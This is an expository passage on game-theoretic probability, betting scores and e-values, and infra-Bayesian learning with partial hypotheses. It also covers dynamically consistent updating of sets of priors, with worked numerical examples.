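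The guarantees still depend on what "random" means. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which also deals with combinations of items, assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. It doesn't cover the case where an adversary has corrupted some of those draws.

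## Probability derived from a betting game, 1939 onwards

The exponential-weights guarantee needs no assumption about how nature produces the losses. Probability theory can also be built without such an assumption. It can start from a game in which one player bets and another is free to choose any outcome, and derive probabilities from the terms of the bets, whereas the usual theory starts from a distribution over outcomes.

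### Ville's gambler

In 1919 Richard von Mises took up the idea of a *collective*, an infinite sequence of results, such as coin tosses, in which the share of heads approaches a limit. The limit must stay the same if one keeps only some tosses, chosen by a rule that uses earlier results. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails is not a collective, because keeping every second toss changes the share of heads from one half to zero or one. Von Mises defined the probability of heads as the limit.

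No sequence can pass the test for every possible rule, so Wald, then still in Vienna, restricted the test to a countable list of rules. Jean Ville, a young French mathematician at the same Vienna seminar, found that this still allowed collectives in which the share of heads approaches one half from one side only, which has probability zero in ordinary probability theory. Ville (2009) recalls the result in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, a translation of a 1955 text.

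A selection rule amounts to a gambling system that bets on some tosses and skips the others. Ville allowed the gambler to change the stakes as well. He found that a gambler who knew that the sequence belonged to a particular set of probability zero could start with one unit of money and win more than any given amount. He called such a betting strategy a *martingale* and made it the basis of his 1939 thesis. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2018) explains that his work inspired Joseph Doob to develop martingales within the standard theory. The statistician Glenn Shafer and the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk later returned to Ville's betting game.

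### Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of their book *Probability and Finance*, describe a game between Skeptic, who bets, and the world, which they often divide into Forecaster and Reality. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Forecaster announces a price m for a ticket.
2. Skeptic buys M tickets. M can be a fraction, or a negative number if Skeptic wants to sell.
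3. Reality announces the ticket's payoff x, and Skeptic's capital changes by M(x − m).

All players see every move. Skeptic must never risk bankruptcy, so the current capital must cover each bet whatever Reality does. For a fair coin, the price is always 0 and the ticket pays 1 for heads and −1 for tails, so Skeptic can bet on either side at even odds.

To connect the game to the world, Shafer and Vovk add the principle that no strategy certain to avoid bankruptcy has a reasonable chance of multiplying its starting capital by a large factor. They don't count this as an axiom or a theorem, because "reasonable chance" has no definition within the game. But it makes the prices testable, because if Skeptic does get rich without risking bankruptcy, that is evidence against the prices.

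Suppose Skeptic bets a tenth of the current capital on heads for 1,000 tosses. Each head multiplies the capital by 1.1 and each tail multiplies it by 0.9, in whatever order they come. If 550 of the tosses are heads, the final capital is

1.1⁵⁵⁰ × 0.9⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 150.

Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests reading such numbers on a scale that Harold Jeffreys made for a similar purpose, on which anything above 100 is decisive evidence. *Ville's inequality* links these numbers to ordinary probability. If the coin is fair, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the game lasts. With a fair coin, this strategy would therefore reach 150 less than 1 per cent of the time.

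The result depends heavily on the strategy, which Skeptic has to choose before seeing the tosses. The table shows what a capital of 1 becomes after 1,000 of them:

| Strategy | 450 heads | 500 heads | 550 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet a tenth on heads | 0.0000003 | 0.007 | 150 |
| Bet a fifth on heads | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.87 |
| Split the capital, betting a tenth of one half on heads and a tenth of the other on tails | 75 | 0.007 | 75 |
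| Ville's strategy | 5.9 | 0.04 | 5.9 |

The last row comes from an example of Ville's. After r heads in n tosses, the gambler puts a fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of the capital on heads and the rest on tails. This strategy needs no advance opinion about the direction or size of the coin's bias, but it earns less than a strategy that happens to suit the coin. Losing money doesn't prove anything about the coin. The Skeptic who bet a fifth on heads ended up with 87 cents for each dollar of starting capital, although the same 550 heads were strong evidence that the coin was unfair.

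### A law of large numbers for every sequence

The strong law of large numbers normally states that the share of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses converges to one half with probability one. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version without probabilities. Skeptic has a betting strategy that never risks bankruptcy and makes Skeptic's capital grow to infinity unless the share of heads converges to one half.

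If Skeptic bets a tenth of its capital on heads each time, Reality can keep that capital below 100 only by choosing at most 547 heads in 1,000 tosses, or 5,273 in 10,000. In the long run, heads can't stay above about 52.5 per cent without making Skeptic rich. If Skeptic bets only a fiftieth each time, the limit is about 50.5 per cent, though the money takes longer to build up.

In the general proof, xᵢ is 1 if toss i is heads and −1 if it is tails, and Skeptic always bets a fraction ε of the capital on heads, where ε is at most 1/2.

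1. After n tosses, the logarithm of the capital is the sum of ln(1 + εxᵢ).
2. Since ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² when t is at least −1/2, this sum is at least ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) − ε²n.
3. If the capital never exceeds some number C, then ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) − ε²n ≤ ln C. Dividing by εn shows that the average of the xᵢ is at most ε + (ln C)/(εn).
4. The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so in the long run the average can't stay above ε, or keep returning to any level above it, while the capital remains bounded.

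Skeptic now divides the starting capital among infinitely many accounts, using them to bet on heads with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and sets up matching accounts for tails. If the average doesn't converge to zero, at least one account grows without bound, and none of the others can go into debt. By setting aside winnings along the way, Skeptic can make the total go to infinity instead of just reaching higher and higher peaks.

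The argument does not depend on how Reality picks the outcomes, and Reality can even look at Skeptic's bet first. Suppose a hostile Reality always chooses the result that costs Skeptic money. If Skeptic has split the capital between heads and tails, as in the third row of the table, the heads account is larger whenever heads are ahead, so Skeptic's net bet is on heads and Reality chooses tails. When tails are ahead, Reality chooses heads. The two counts therefore never differ by more than one, which satisfies the law.

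In Shafer and Vovk's game, Reality could be a list of results fixed in advance, without strategy or regard to Skeptic. They aren't proposing "a rational, diabolical reality" as a substitute for a random one. Their assumption is weaker than randomness and, unlike Wald's rule, doesn't need an argument for acting as if nature were hostile. Skeptic's theorem holds in every case, including the worst, and nobody has to rank acts by their worst outcomes.

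*Borel's Law of Large Numbers*, the opening chapter of Shafer and Vovk's 2019 book *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, extends the idea to bounded outcomes of any size and lets Forecaster change the price each round. If the average gap between outcomes and forecasts doesn't converge to zero, Skeptic can profit. In a 2019 interview, *Q&A for Glenn Shafer*, Shafer called the game a complement, and sometimes an alternative, to the established theory.

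### Prices and sets of priors

The same game gives prices for payoffs that depend on several rounds. The *upper price* of a payoff is the smallest starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure of ending with at least that payoff. The *lower price* is the most that Skeptic could pay for it and still be sure of not losing money overall. (Skeptic may borrow along the way, since only the final balance matters here.) In symbols, for a payoff ξ,

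upper price of ξ = the lowest K₀ from which some strategy ends with at least ξ, whatever Reality does;

lower price of ξ = −(upper price of −ξ).

If the set of such K₀ has no lowest member, its greatest lower bound takes that place.

*How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) traces this way of calculating back to Blaise Pascal. In 1654 Pascal considered a game in which Paul would win 64 pistoles only if he won the next two rounds. With 16 pistoles, Paul could bet them all on winning the first round, then bet the resulting 32 on the second, and have 64 if he won both. Both prices are therefore 16, and Paul's probability of winning is 16/64, or 1/4. The probability is a price, which Paul works out by planning his bets rather than counting equally likely cases.

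The two prices can differ when fewer bets are available. Suppose a ticket pays 1 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, and a dealer sells these tickets for 0.4 each but buys them for only 0.2. Crop A brings the farmer 0 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one, with payoffs treated as money. Someone who buys the crop for 6 and ten tickets for 4 spends 10 and gets back 10 in either kind of year, so the lower price of A is 6. Crop B brings in 6 in a dry year and 3 in a wet one. Its buyer sells three tickets for 0.6 and keeps 3 in either kind of year after paying out on them, so the lower price of B is 3.6.

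These are the MEU values for probabilities of a dry year from 0.2 to 0.4. Shafer and colleagues state the general result for games with finitely many outcomes and a fixed number of rounds, in which Forecaster's offers depend only on past outcomes. The lower price of a payoff is its lowest expected value over all distributions under which none of the available bets has a positive expected gain. So a minimum over priors can come from a hedging calculation, without assuming that anyone is pessimistic. The link between the two depends on convex sets, as does Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof. Ville was the first to use convex sets to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem, which he did in 1938.

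The offers determine which priors belong in the set, but that doesn't explain why the dealer charges 0.4 and not 0.5. The lower price also matters most to someone who can trade at those prices. If the farmer can't buy tickets, the fact that ten of them would guarantee 6 is no reason to value crop A at 6.

Some sets of priors also can't arise from offers made one round at a time. Suppose the dealer makes the same offers two years running, and a contract pays 1 if the first year is wet and the second dry, but costs 1 if the first is dry and the second wet. If the years are independent and the chance of a dry year is unknown but the same in both, the contract's expected value is zero whatever that chance is. Its lower price is −0.2, however, because the offers also allow the chance of a dry year to be 0.4 in the first year and 0.2 in the second. A farmer could rule out such changes under Gilboa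 and Schmeidler's axioms, but the dealer's yearly offers don't exclude them.

The two approaches differ more deeply when a theory covers only part of what happens. Genetics gives probabilities for a child's genes once we know who the parents are, but not for who has children with whom. One could represent this by a set containing every distribution over couples. Shafer and colleagues find that philosophically awkward, since we may not want to claim that the choice of partner follows any probability law, even an unknown one. In the game, Reality simply announces the parents, and Forecaster offers no bets on them. (Infra-Bayesians have used similar betting arguments to forecast with incomplete models and to build estimators that work like prediction markets.)

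### Testing by betting

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), Shafer proposed using the game in everyday statistics. Scientists usually report a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if the hypothesis under test is true. Shafer suggested reporting a *betting score* instead, the factor by which a bet against the hypothesis multiplied the money at risk. He thought a score of 5 might deserve attention and a score of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The money is only a way of keeping score, so the method needs no utilities and no prior.

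Every such score is a likelihood ratio. For the coin, betting a tenth of the capital on heads multiplies the capital by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) for each head and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) for each tail, so the bet compares the fair coin with one that lands heads 55 per cent of the time. The ratio in Wald's sequential test for shells is likewise the capital of someone who bets against a good lot by putting 30 per cent of their money on each shell being defective and 70 per cent on its being sound.

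In one of Shafer's examples, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and the question is whether its mean is 0 or 37. The result is 16.5, which gives a p-value just under 0.05 for a mean of 0, so a conventional test rejects that mean. Betting gives the more sensible answer here, because 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37, and someone who bet on 37 would have lost more than half their money.

A bettor can also decide when to stop while the data are coming in. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin and computes a p-value after every toss will eventually get one below 0.05. Ville's inequality applies to the whole run, so stopping at a favourable moment doesn't invalidate a betting score.

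The obvious weakness is the choice of bet, as the coin table showed. To convert a p-value p into a score, Shafer suggested 1/√p − 1, mainly because it is easy to remember, and he called the choice of conversion fundamentally arbitrary. For 550 heads, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0009, which gives a score of 33 instead of 150. *There are natural scores* (2021), a published comment, disagreed that the choice is arbitrary, arguing that the purpose of a study can justify some scores over others. It also asked for real examples in which the assumptions behind the test are themselves in doubt. This seems fair, because a large score counts against all the assumptions jointly, including the independence of the tosses.

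Since about 2020 statisticians have studied these scores under the name *e-values*. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define an *e-variable* as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis. Its observed value is the e-value. A researcher can multiply the e-values from successive bets if each bet meets this condition given the earlier results, even when a different team ran each study and the first result prompted the second. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such bets to test language models on questions chosen one at a time.

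Chugg and colleagues also give an example with no serious alternative hypothesis. If a program like zip shortens a string of supposedly random bits by k bits, the e-value against randomness is 2ᵏ. Saving 20 bits gives an e-value of more than a million, although nobody believes that zip describes how the bits came about. A low e-value need not support the hypothesis, because someone who never bets always has an e-value of 1.

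When a hypothesis contains several distributions, Skeptic plays a separate game against each of them on the same data, and the evidence against the hypothesis is at most the smallest of Skeptic's fortunes. This is again a minimum over a set of distributions, but it protects the hypothesis rather than the decision maker. Suppose the hypothesis is that the chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6, and Skeptic bets on 0.55 in both games. After 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, Skeptic has about 150 in the first game and 172 in the second, so the e-value is 150. If the hypothesis allows every chance from 0.5 to 0.6, it includes 0.55 itself. This bet can win nothing against 0.55, so the e-value falls to 1.

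## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world, 2017–2025

A geneticist who can predict a child's genes, but not who will have children with whom, has a theory of only part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, thinks any learning machine will be in the same position. She wants to prove that such machines will perform well, but the usual proofs assume that one of the machine's hypotheses describes its environment completely and correctly.

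### A learner smaller than its world

This assumption is called *realizability*. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if a Bayesian gives the true environment a positive prior probability, however small, the Bayesian's predictions eventually match what happens.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Kosoy gave two reasons why a learner can't have an exact model of itself. First, a learner that heard a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite. Second, a learner has to work with all its hypotheses, which takes more computation than any one of them. So no hypothesis can exactly model a world that includes the learner. Kosoy described Bayesians as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

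Vinayak Pathak questioned whether a learner has to be able to run a hypothesis to find out that it is true. Suppose a machine labels each network with the size of either the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner who can choose the network can submit one in which every point is joined to every other. The label is then the number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived, and that any class of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that learning is impossible.

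Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how a Bayesian can fail when every hypothesis is false. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias puts the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). This is *Laplace's rule of succession*, and it is also the fraction that Ville's gambler staked on heads. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast approaches one half, which is at least the best available approximation. But suppose the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. After 31 tosses there have been 21 heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. The forecast takes 11 of those tosses to fall to one half, and this delay roughly doubles with each run.

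As guaranteed, exponential weights still loses only slightly more than the best fixed bias would have, but no fixed bias predicts this sequence well.

A learner that also chooses actions can fail completely. In Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), a learner has one action with loss 0 and another that always has loss 1. All its hypotheses are bandits, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the current action. The learner takes the loss-1 action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the loss-0 action at the first exception. If the observations are fair coin tosses, it takes the loss-1 action twice on average, and no other bandit makes that number much higher, so the policy has low regret under every hypothesis. But if the observations always alternate, the learner takes the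 loss-1 action forever.

One could add alternating sequences to the class, and every other pattern that a machine with finitely many states can produce. The policy could still fail on a sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1). This sequence follows a fixed rule, but such a machine would almost never produce it. Matolcsi admits that the flaw is contrived and that real training might not produce it. The example still shows that low regret within a class does not guarantee good performance outside it.

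### Leaving the rest open

Kosoy's remedy allows a *partial hypothesis*, which constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For an infinite sequence of bits, one example is "every even-numbered bit is 0". Kosoy represents this hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that satisfy it, including some in which no computer could predict the odd-numbered bits. The set is closed and convex. Averaging its members into a single distribution would assign definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, which the hypothesis is meant to leave open.

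*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) showed that a forecaster can learn hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Given any countable list of these hypotheses, Kosoy constructed a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every hypothesis on the list that the true distribution satisfies. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an adversary who sees the forecasts may control whatever the true ones don't describe.

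Her method is a betting game like those of Shafer and Vovk. Suppose the forecaster gives the next even bit a probability of 0.3 of being 1. A gambler who believes that every even bit is 0 sells a ticket on 1 for 0.3 and keeps the money if the hypothesis is true. More generally, whenever the forecast lies outside a convex set of distributions, a hyperplane separates the two and defines a bet with a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. (Gilboa and Schmeidler used the same separating hyperplane theorem to derive their priors.) Kosoy sets the forecasts so that the gamblers together never make a net profit. Because their budgets limit their losses, no single gambler can win without limit, so the forecasts have to approach every true hypothesis.

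The sets can also constrain probabilities. For example, a sensor with three possible readings might report one at random 30 per cent of the time and otherwise work correctly. The corresponding hypothesis is that each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1, with no assumption about the process the sensor measures.

An ideal Bayesian may not need sets to make such forecasts. *Solomonoff induction* mixes all computable ways of predicting a sequence, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied sequences in which each even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. The method learns this pattern if its probabilities for 0 and 1 are rescaled to add up to one, but can fail otherwise. Learning may still be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected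 bits and online classification*, proved that for some computable patterns the total error on the predictable bits grows without limit, although the total squared error stays bounded.

Kusum (2026) obtained a better bound in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* by letting hypotheses use the predictor's own forecasts. One such hypothesis predicts 0 on every even bit and copies the predictor on every odd bit. The predictor gives any sequence of bits at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that this hypothesis gives it, where k is the length of the hypothesis's description in bits, plus a constant. Both give the odd bits the same probabilities, so these cancel, and the probabilities that the predictor gave to the zeros on even bits must have a product of at least 2⁻ᵏ. If k is 20, the predictor can give a probability of one half or less to at most 20 of these zeros, however long the sequence.

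So sets aren't essential for forecasting, but forecasting without them takes a predictor that no real computer could run. Kusum's predictor needs a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The predictor still gives probabilities for the odd bits, and someone who maximises expected utility will bet on them.

### Laws

In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended the idea from forecasting to action in a series of online posts, which introduced infra-Bayesianism. (Their full theory uses affine measures, which they needed for updating, but sets of distributions are enough here.)

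A *policy* π gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. An *environment* gives the probability of each possible next observation after every history and action. Together they determine a probability distribution over complete histories. A *law* Λ assigns to each policy π a closed convex set Λ(π) of such distributions. One way to construct a law is to take a set of environments, combine each with π, and add all mixtures and boundary points. The set Λ(π) depends on π because the learner's actions affect what can happen.

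The value of a policy under a law is its lowest expected payoff over the set,

min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[payoff].

Infra-Bayesians picture this minimisation as an adversary called Murphy, who knows the policy and may do anything that the law allows. A learner usually has several laws, Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on, and a prior that gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on. It chooses the policy with the highest weighted average,

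w₁ × (value under Λ₁) + w₂ × (value under Λ₂) + …

Suppose a learner sees 20 bits and can bet 1 at even odds on each of them or pass. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the law that every even bit is 0, 0.4 to the law that every even bit is 1, and 0.2 to a law that allows anything. None of the laws constrains the odd bits, so Murphy would make any bet on them lose. Consider a policy that passes on the odd bits, watches the first even bit, bets that each later even bit will match it, and stops after a loss. It wins 9 under each of the first two laws and loses 1 under the third, so its value is

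0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.

Never betting has a value of 0. If the learner instead combined all three laws into one set, that set would allow anything, so the policy would have a value of −1 and the learner would never bet. A prior over laws lets the learner exploit a regularity that it isn't sure exists.

### Omega's bets

Gelb uses a story about bets to argue that a Bayesian needs sets for more than forecasting. In the story, there are two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, a very good predictor who knows the answers, chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

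Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his choice of answer affects neither the truth nor which question Omega asks. Whatever his prior, at least one of the two answers to the question he hears has a probability of one half or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and he bets. But Omega has foreseen his answers to both questions and asks one that he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so his actual average is

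0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 a round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set containing every distribution that Bob could have used. If she plans to answer yes to both questions, her expected payoff is −0.475 under a distribution in the set where Omega always asks a question whose answer is no, if either question has that answer. Every other plan for answering both questions has a similar worst case. Declining has a value of 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

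Bob can escape too, if he drops his assumption and considers that Omega's choice of question may depend on how he would answer. Gelb calls the resulting causal structure odd, because Bob has to treat his answer as evidence about the truth. It seems less odd given that Omega predicted his answer. If Bob gives probability h to this hostile Omega and otherwise assumes that the question is chosen at random, he expects 0.05 − 0.525h from betting, so he declines if h is above about 0.095. Even a Bayesian who never thought of Omega could keep a record of his bets and stop after seeing that he won only a quarter of them.

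Bob's method requires him to include the right hypothesis in advance and give it a probability. Omega could use a subtler strategy, such as letting him win for a while, and a Bayesian with less computing power than Omega can't list every strategy. Ingrid doesn't have to list them, but if the questions really are chosen at random, she earns 0.05 less per round than Bob unless she also has a law that describes random questions and she tests it.

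The story also works only if Omega can predict any coin the players toss. Otherwise a player could choose an answer by coin toss, as with Ellsberg's urns, and gain 0.05 a round on average against any Omega. Kosoy and Appel rule out this strategy by treating policies as deterministic and coins as part of the environment, where Murphy may control them.

### Where the set comes from

Partial hypotheses are a better way to choose the set of priors than a contamination fraction or an entropy bound. For example, "every even bit is 0" is a claim about the world. It determines exactly which distributions are in the set, and a single 1 in an even position refutes it. The set also doesn't depend on how cautious anyone is, which removes much of the ambiguity about whether Bob's range of 3/8 to 5/8 for an urn reflected his beliefs or his caution.

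Some laws still contain numbers that may seem arbitrary, such as the minimum probability of 0.1 for each of the sensor's readings. The learner doesn't have to choose between 0.1 and 0.05, because it can include both laws. It can come to rely on the stronger law if that law is true, and it can still use the weaker one if not, provided the weaker one is true.

A law can also help when it describes only part of a regularity. Matolcsi returns to the policy that fails on the square-free sequence. Suppose the costly action still carries a loss of 1, and each observation of 1 now adds a loss of 10. If the learner's only law allows anything, Murphy does best by producing a 1 every time, for a loss of 10 a round. He has no reason to produce the square-free sequence, which has a 1 only at square-free positions, about 60.8 per cent of the total. The policy's failure on that sequence therefore doesn't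 increase its worst-case loss.

If we add a law that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, with the rest unconstrained, Murphy can produce a 1 at no more than two thirds of positions, for a loss of about 6.67 a round. If he follows the square-free sequence instead, the loss from observations is about 6.08, but he also tricks the flawed policy into the action that adds a loss of 1, for a total of 7.08. The flaw now adds at least 0.41 a round to the worst case, so a policy with low regret under this law can't have it, even though none of the learner's hypotheses fully describes the sequence.

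This protection depends on having a suitable law. Matolcsi called it an open question whether some class of laws can be small enough for an agent to use and still come close enough to every environment the agent might meet. Kosoy replied that it is natural to assume a rich and tractable prior exists. She pointed to deep learning, where simple algorithms perform well in many different fields. This success is some evidence that the world has regularities a limited learner can find, but it doesn't identify the laws.

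The weights that the prior gives to hypotheses also matter. Matolcsi imagines observations that promise the agent, in Morse code, a large reward if it keeps taking the action that reduces its reward until a certain round. The large reward never comes, and a new promise begins. An agent can go on complying for a substantial part of its life if its prior gives more weight to hypotheses in which the promises are true, and such messages are very unlikely under its other hypotheses. This can happen to both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents, though a prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent it in both cases.

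Aram Ebtekar, one of Kusum's mentors, and a colleague questioned the prior in an online exchange with Kosoy. They found it strange to average over laws and then assume the worst within each one. They also asked what could justify assigning a probability to each law if the truth lies outside the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the class can still contain a law that describes the truth more coarsely. For example, one could start with a simplicity prior over complete hypotheses that are too complex to compute with, then replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that it satisfies and give that law the hypothesis's weight.

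She also offered an interpretation in which the weights aren't beliefs. Complex laws are harder to learn, so a designer can give them less weight and tolerate more regret under them. Or the designer can use no prior and require low regret under every law in the class, as her own regret theorems do. Both are reasonable ways to specify what a learner should achieve, but any weights then reflect the designer's priorities. The first answer does treat the weights as probabilities, but someone must still choose the simplicity prior and the law that replaces each hypothesis.

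## Updating a set of priors consistently, 1993–2020

The learner who bet on 20 bits chose a whole policy before seeing the first bit. Most decision makers would rather decide as they go, which requires revising their beliefs after each observation. They would also like *dynamic consistency*, which means that if they judged a plan best beforehand, they still judge it best under their revised beliefs after the observations it provided for.

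A Bayesian who updates by Bayes's rule will still want to follow the plan that looked best before new information arrived. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, proved that for people who maximise expected utility no other update guarantees this consistency, unless the update may depend on which options are available. But someone who follows maxmin expected utility (MEU) and applies Bayes's rule to each prior separately can end up abandoning a good plan.

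### A coin and two payment schemes

Kosoy and Appel illustrated the problem in 2020 with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to you, and you say "heads" or "tails". One of two payment schemes is in force, and you have no idea which:

| Coin | You say | COPY pays | REVERSE HEADS pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
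| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Saying "tails" after tails can't do any harm, which leaves two plans to compare. Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. Matching the coin earns 1 and 0.25. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.25, so maximin selects "tails" every time. (With a private coin you could guarantee 0.625, by saying "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, but infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic.)

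Now the coin lands heads. Both schemes gave that a probability of one half, so you have learned nothing about which is in force. If you update each scheme separately, saying "heads" yields 1 or 0 and saying "tails" yields 0 or 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so you no longer have a reason to stick to the plan. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's posts changed one number so that you would have a reason to abandon it. If REVERSE HEADS yields 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, always saying "tails" is still the best plan beforehand, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3. But once you see heads, saying "heads" has the better worst case, 0.1 against 0.

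Before the toss, Murphy has to pick one scheme for both sides of the coin. The plan is safe because COPY, under which "tails" earns nothing after heads, is also the scheme under which the plan earns most after tails. Updating each scheme separately ignores that compensation. Adding what the plan would have earned on the other side of the coin restores it. That amount is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. In the original game, "heads" is then worth 1 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. These are the values of the two plans before the toss, and "tails" is again the better choice because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

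### Earlier repairs

Economists knew the problem from the Ellsberg urn game that Al-Najjar and Weinstein used to argue against MEU. Hanany and Klibanoff's version (with the colours changed here to match) narrows the probability of black to between 1/4 and 5/12 and pays 1 for a correct bet. The best plan is again to bet on red, or on black if you also hold a ticket that pays 1 on yellow.

If you update every prior on the news that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red is between 4/9 and 4/7, and the probability of black is between 3/7 and 5/9. Red has the higher minimum, so you bet on red with or without the ticket.

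Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, nevertheless gave axioms for this rule. Her main axiom is a limited form of consistency. If a bet is worth a sure amount y once an event has happened, then the same bet, changed to pay y if the event doesn't happen, must also be worth y beforehand. The urn example satisfies this axiom, since a bet on red is worth 4/9 after the announcement, and a bet on red that also pays 4/9 on yellow is worth 4/9 before the draw. Pires admits that the rule may seem extreme, because it keeps priors that gave the observed event a tiny probability. She thinks it suits a cautious person, who wouldn't reject a prior unless sure it was wrong.

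Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a family of rules in 1993, which Pires also describes. To compare two acts after an event, you apply your original preferences to them, with the same fixed payoff filled in wherever the event doesn't happen. The choice of payoff matters under MEU, though not under the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for the best possible prize, as if you were disappointed that the event had occurred. For preferences that fit both MEU and Schmeidler's Choquet rule, this amounts to *maximum likelihood* updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the event its highest probability. In the urn that leaves one prior, with 4/9 for red and 5/9 for black, so you always bet on black. Now the person without the ticket abandons the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff report that every update rule in the earlier literature reverses at least one of the two plans.

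In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept Bayes's rule for every prior and instead restricted the set of priors. They required the set to be *rectangular*, which means that if you combine the probability of an event from one prior, the beliefs given the event from a second, and the beliefs given its absence from a third, the result is also in the set. You can then work backwards from the last decision without contradicting the original plan.

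In the coin game, a rectangular set would have to include a scheme that pays like COPY after tails and like REVERSE HEADS after heads, and also the opposite combination. Always saying "tails" then guarantees only 0.25, the same as matching the coin. The plan and the update agree, but only because you have discarded the information that one scheme governs both sides. In the urn, a rectangular set would admit probabilities of red from about 0.26 to 0.43, although you know that exactly a third of the balls are red. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, a later paper by Hanany and Klibanoff, explains that Epstein and Schneider used a strong notion of consistency, which would have forced them back to expected utility if they hadn't limited the events it applied to.

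Hanany and Klibanoff's own rule lets the update depend on the plan. In its most cautious form, it drops only the priors under which the planned act's expected value is too low. Without the ticket, you keep the priors that give red a probability between 1/2 and 4/7, and you bet on red. With the ticket, you keep those that give red a probability between 4/9 and 1/2, which allows you to bet on black as planned. The rule works for every set of priors and every event that has positive probability under all of them. On rectangular sets, it gives the same result as updating every prior.

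It gives up the idea that beliefs depend only on your earlier beliefs and what you have seen since, because they now also depend on which options you had, even ones you would never take. Suppose you could also accept 19/36 for certain once you know the ball isn't yellow. Neither plan changes, but you now have to put the probability of red at 19/36 or more without the ticket and at 17/36 or less with it. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no consistent rule can avoid this dependence if the updated preferences must again follow MEU. Their rule also guarantees only that the planned act stays optimal, so the ranking of the other acts may change.

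Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, developed short algorithms for these updates, so the dependence need not make them hard to compute. Others have kept looking for rules that don't start from consistency. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposed keeping the conditional beliefs one is more confident in and giving up the rest. This framework includes both maximum likelihood and updating every prior as special cases.

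### Affine measures

Kosoy and Appel's repair stores the missing compensation alongside the beliefs. An *affine measure* is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1. The second, b, is a constant of at least zero that records value from branches already ruled out. The value of a payoff function f, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

m(f) + b,

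where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. An *infradistribution* is a set of these pairs, and its value for f is the lowest value that any pair gives. An ordinary set of priors is the case in which every total is 1 and every b is 0.

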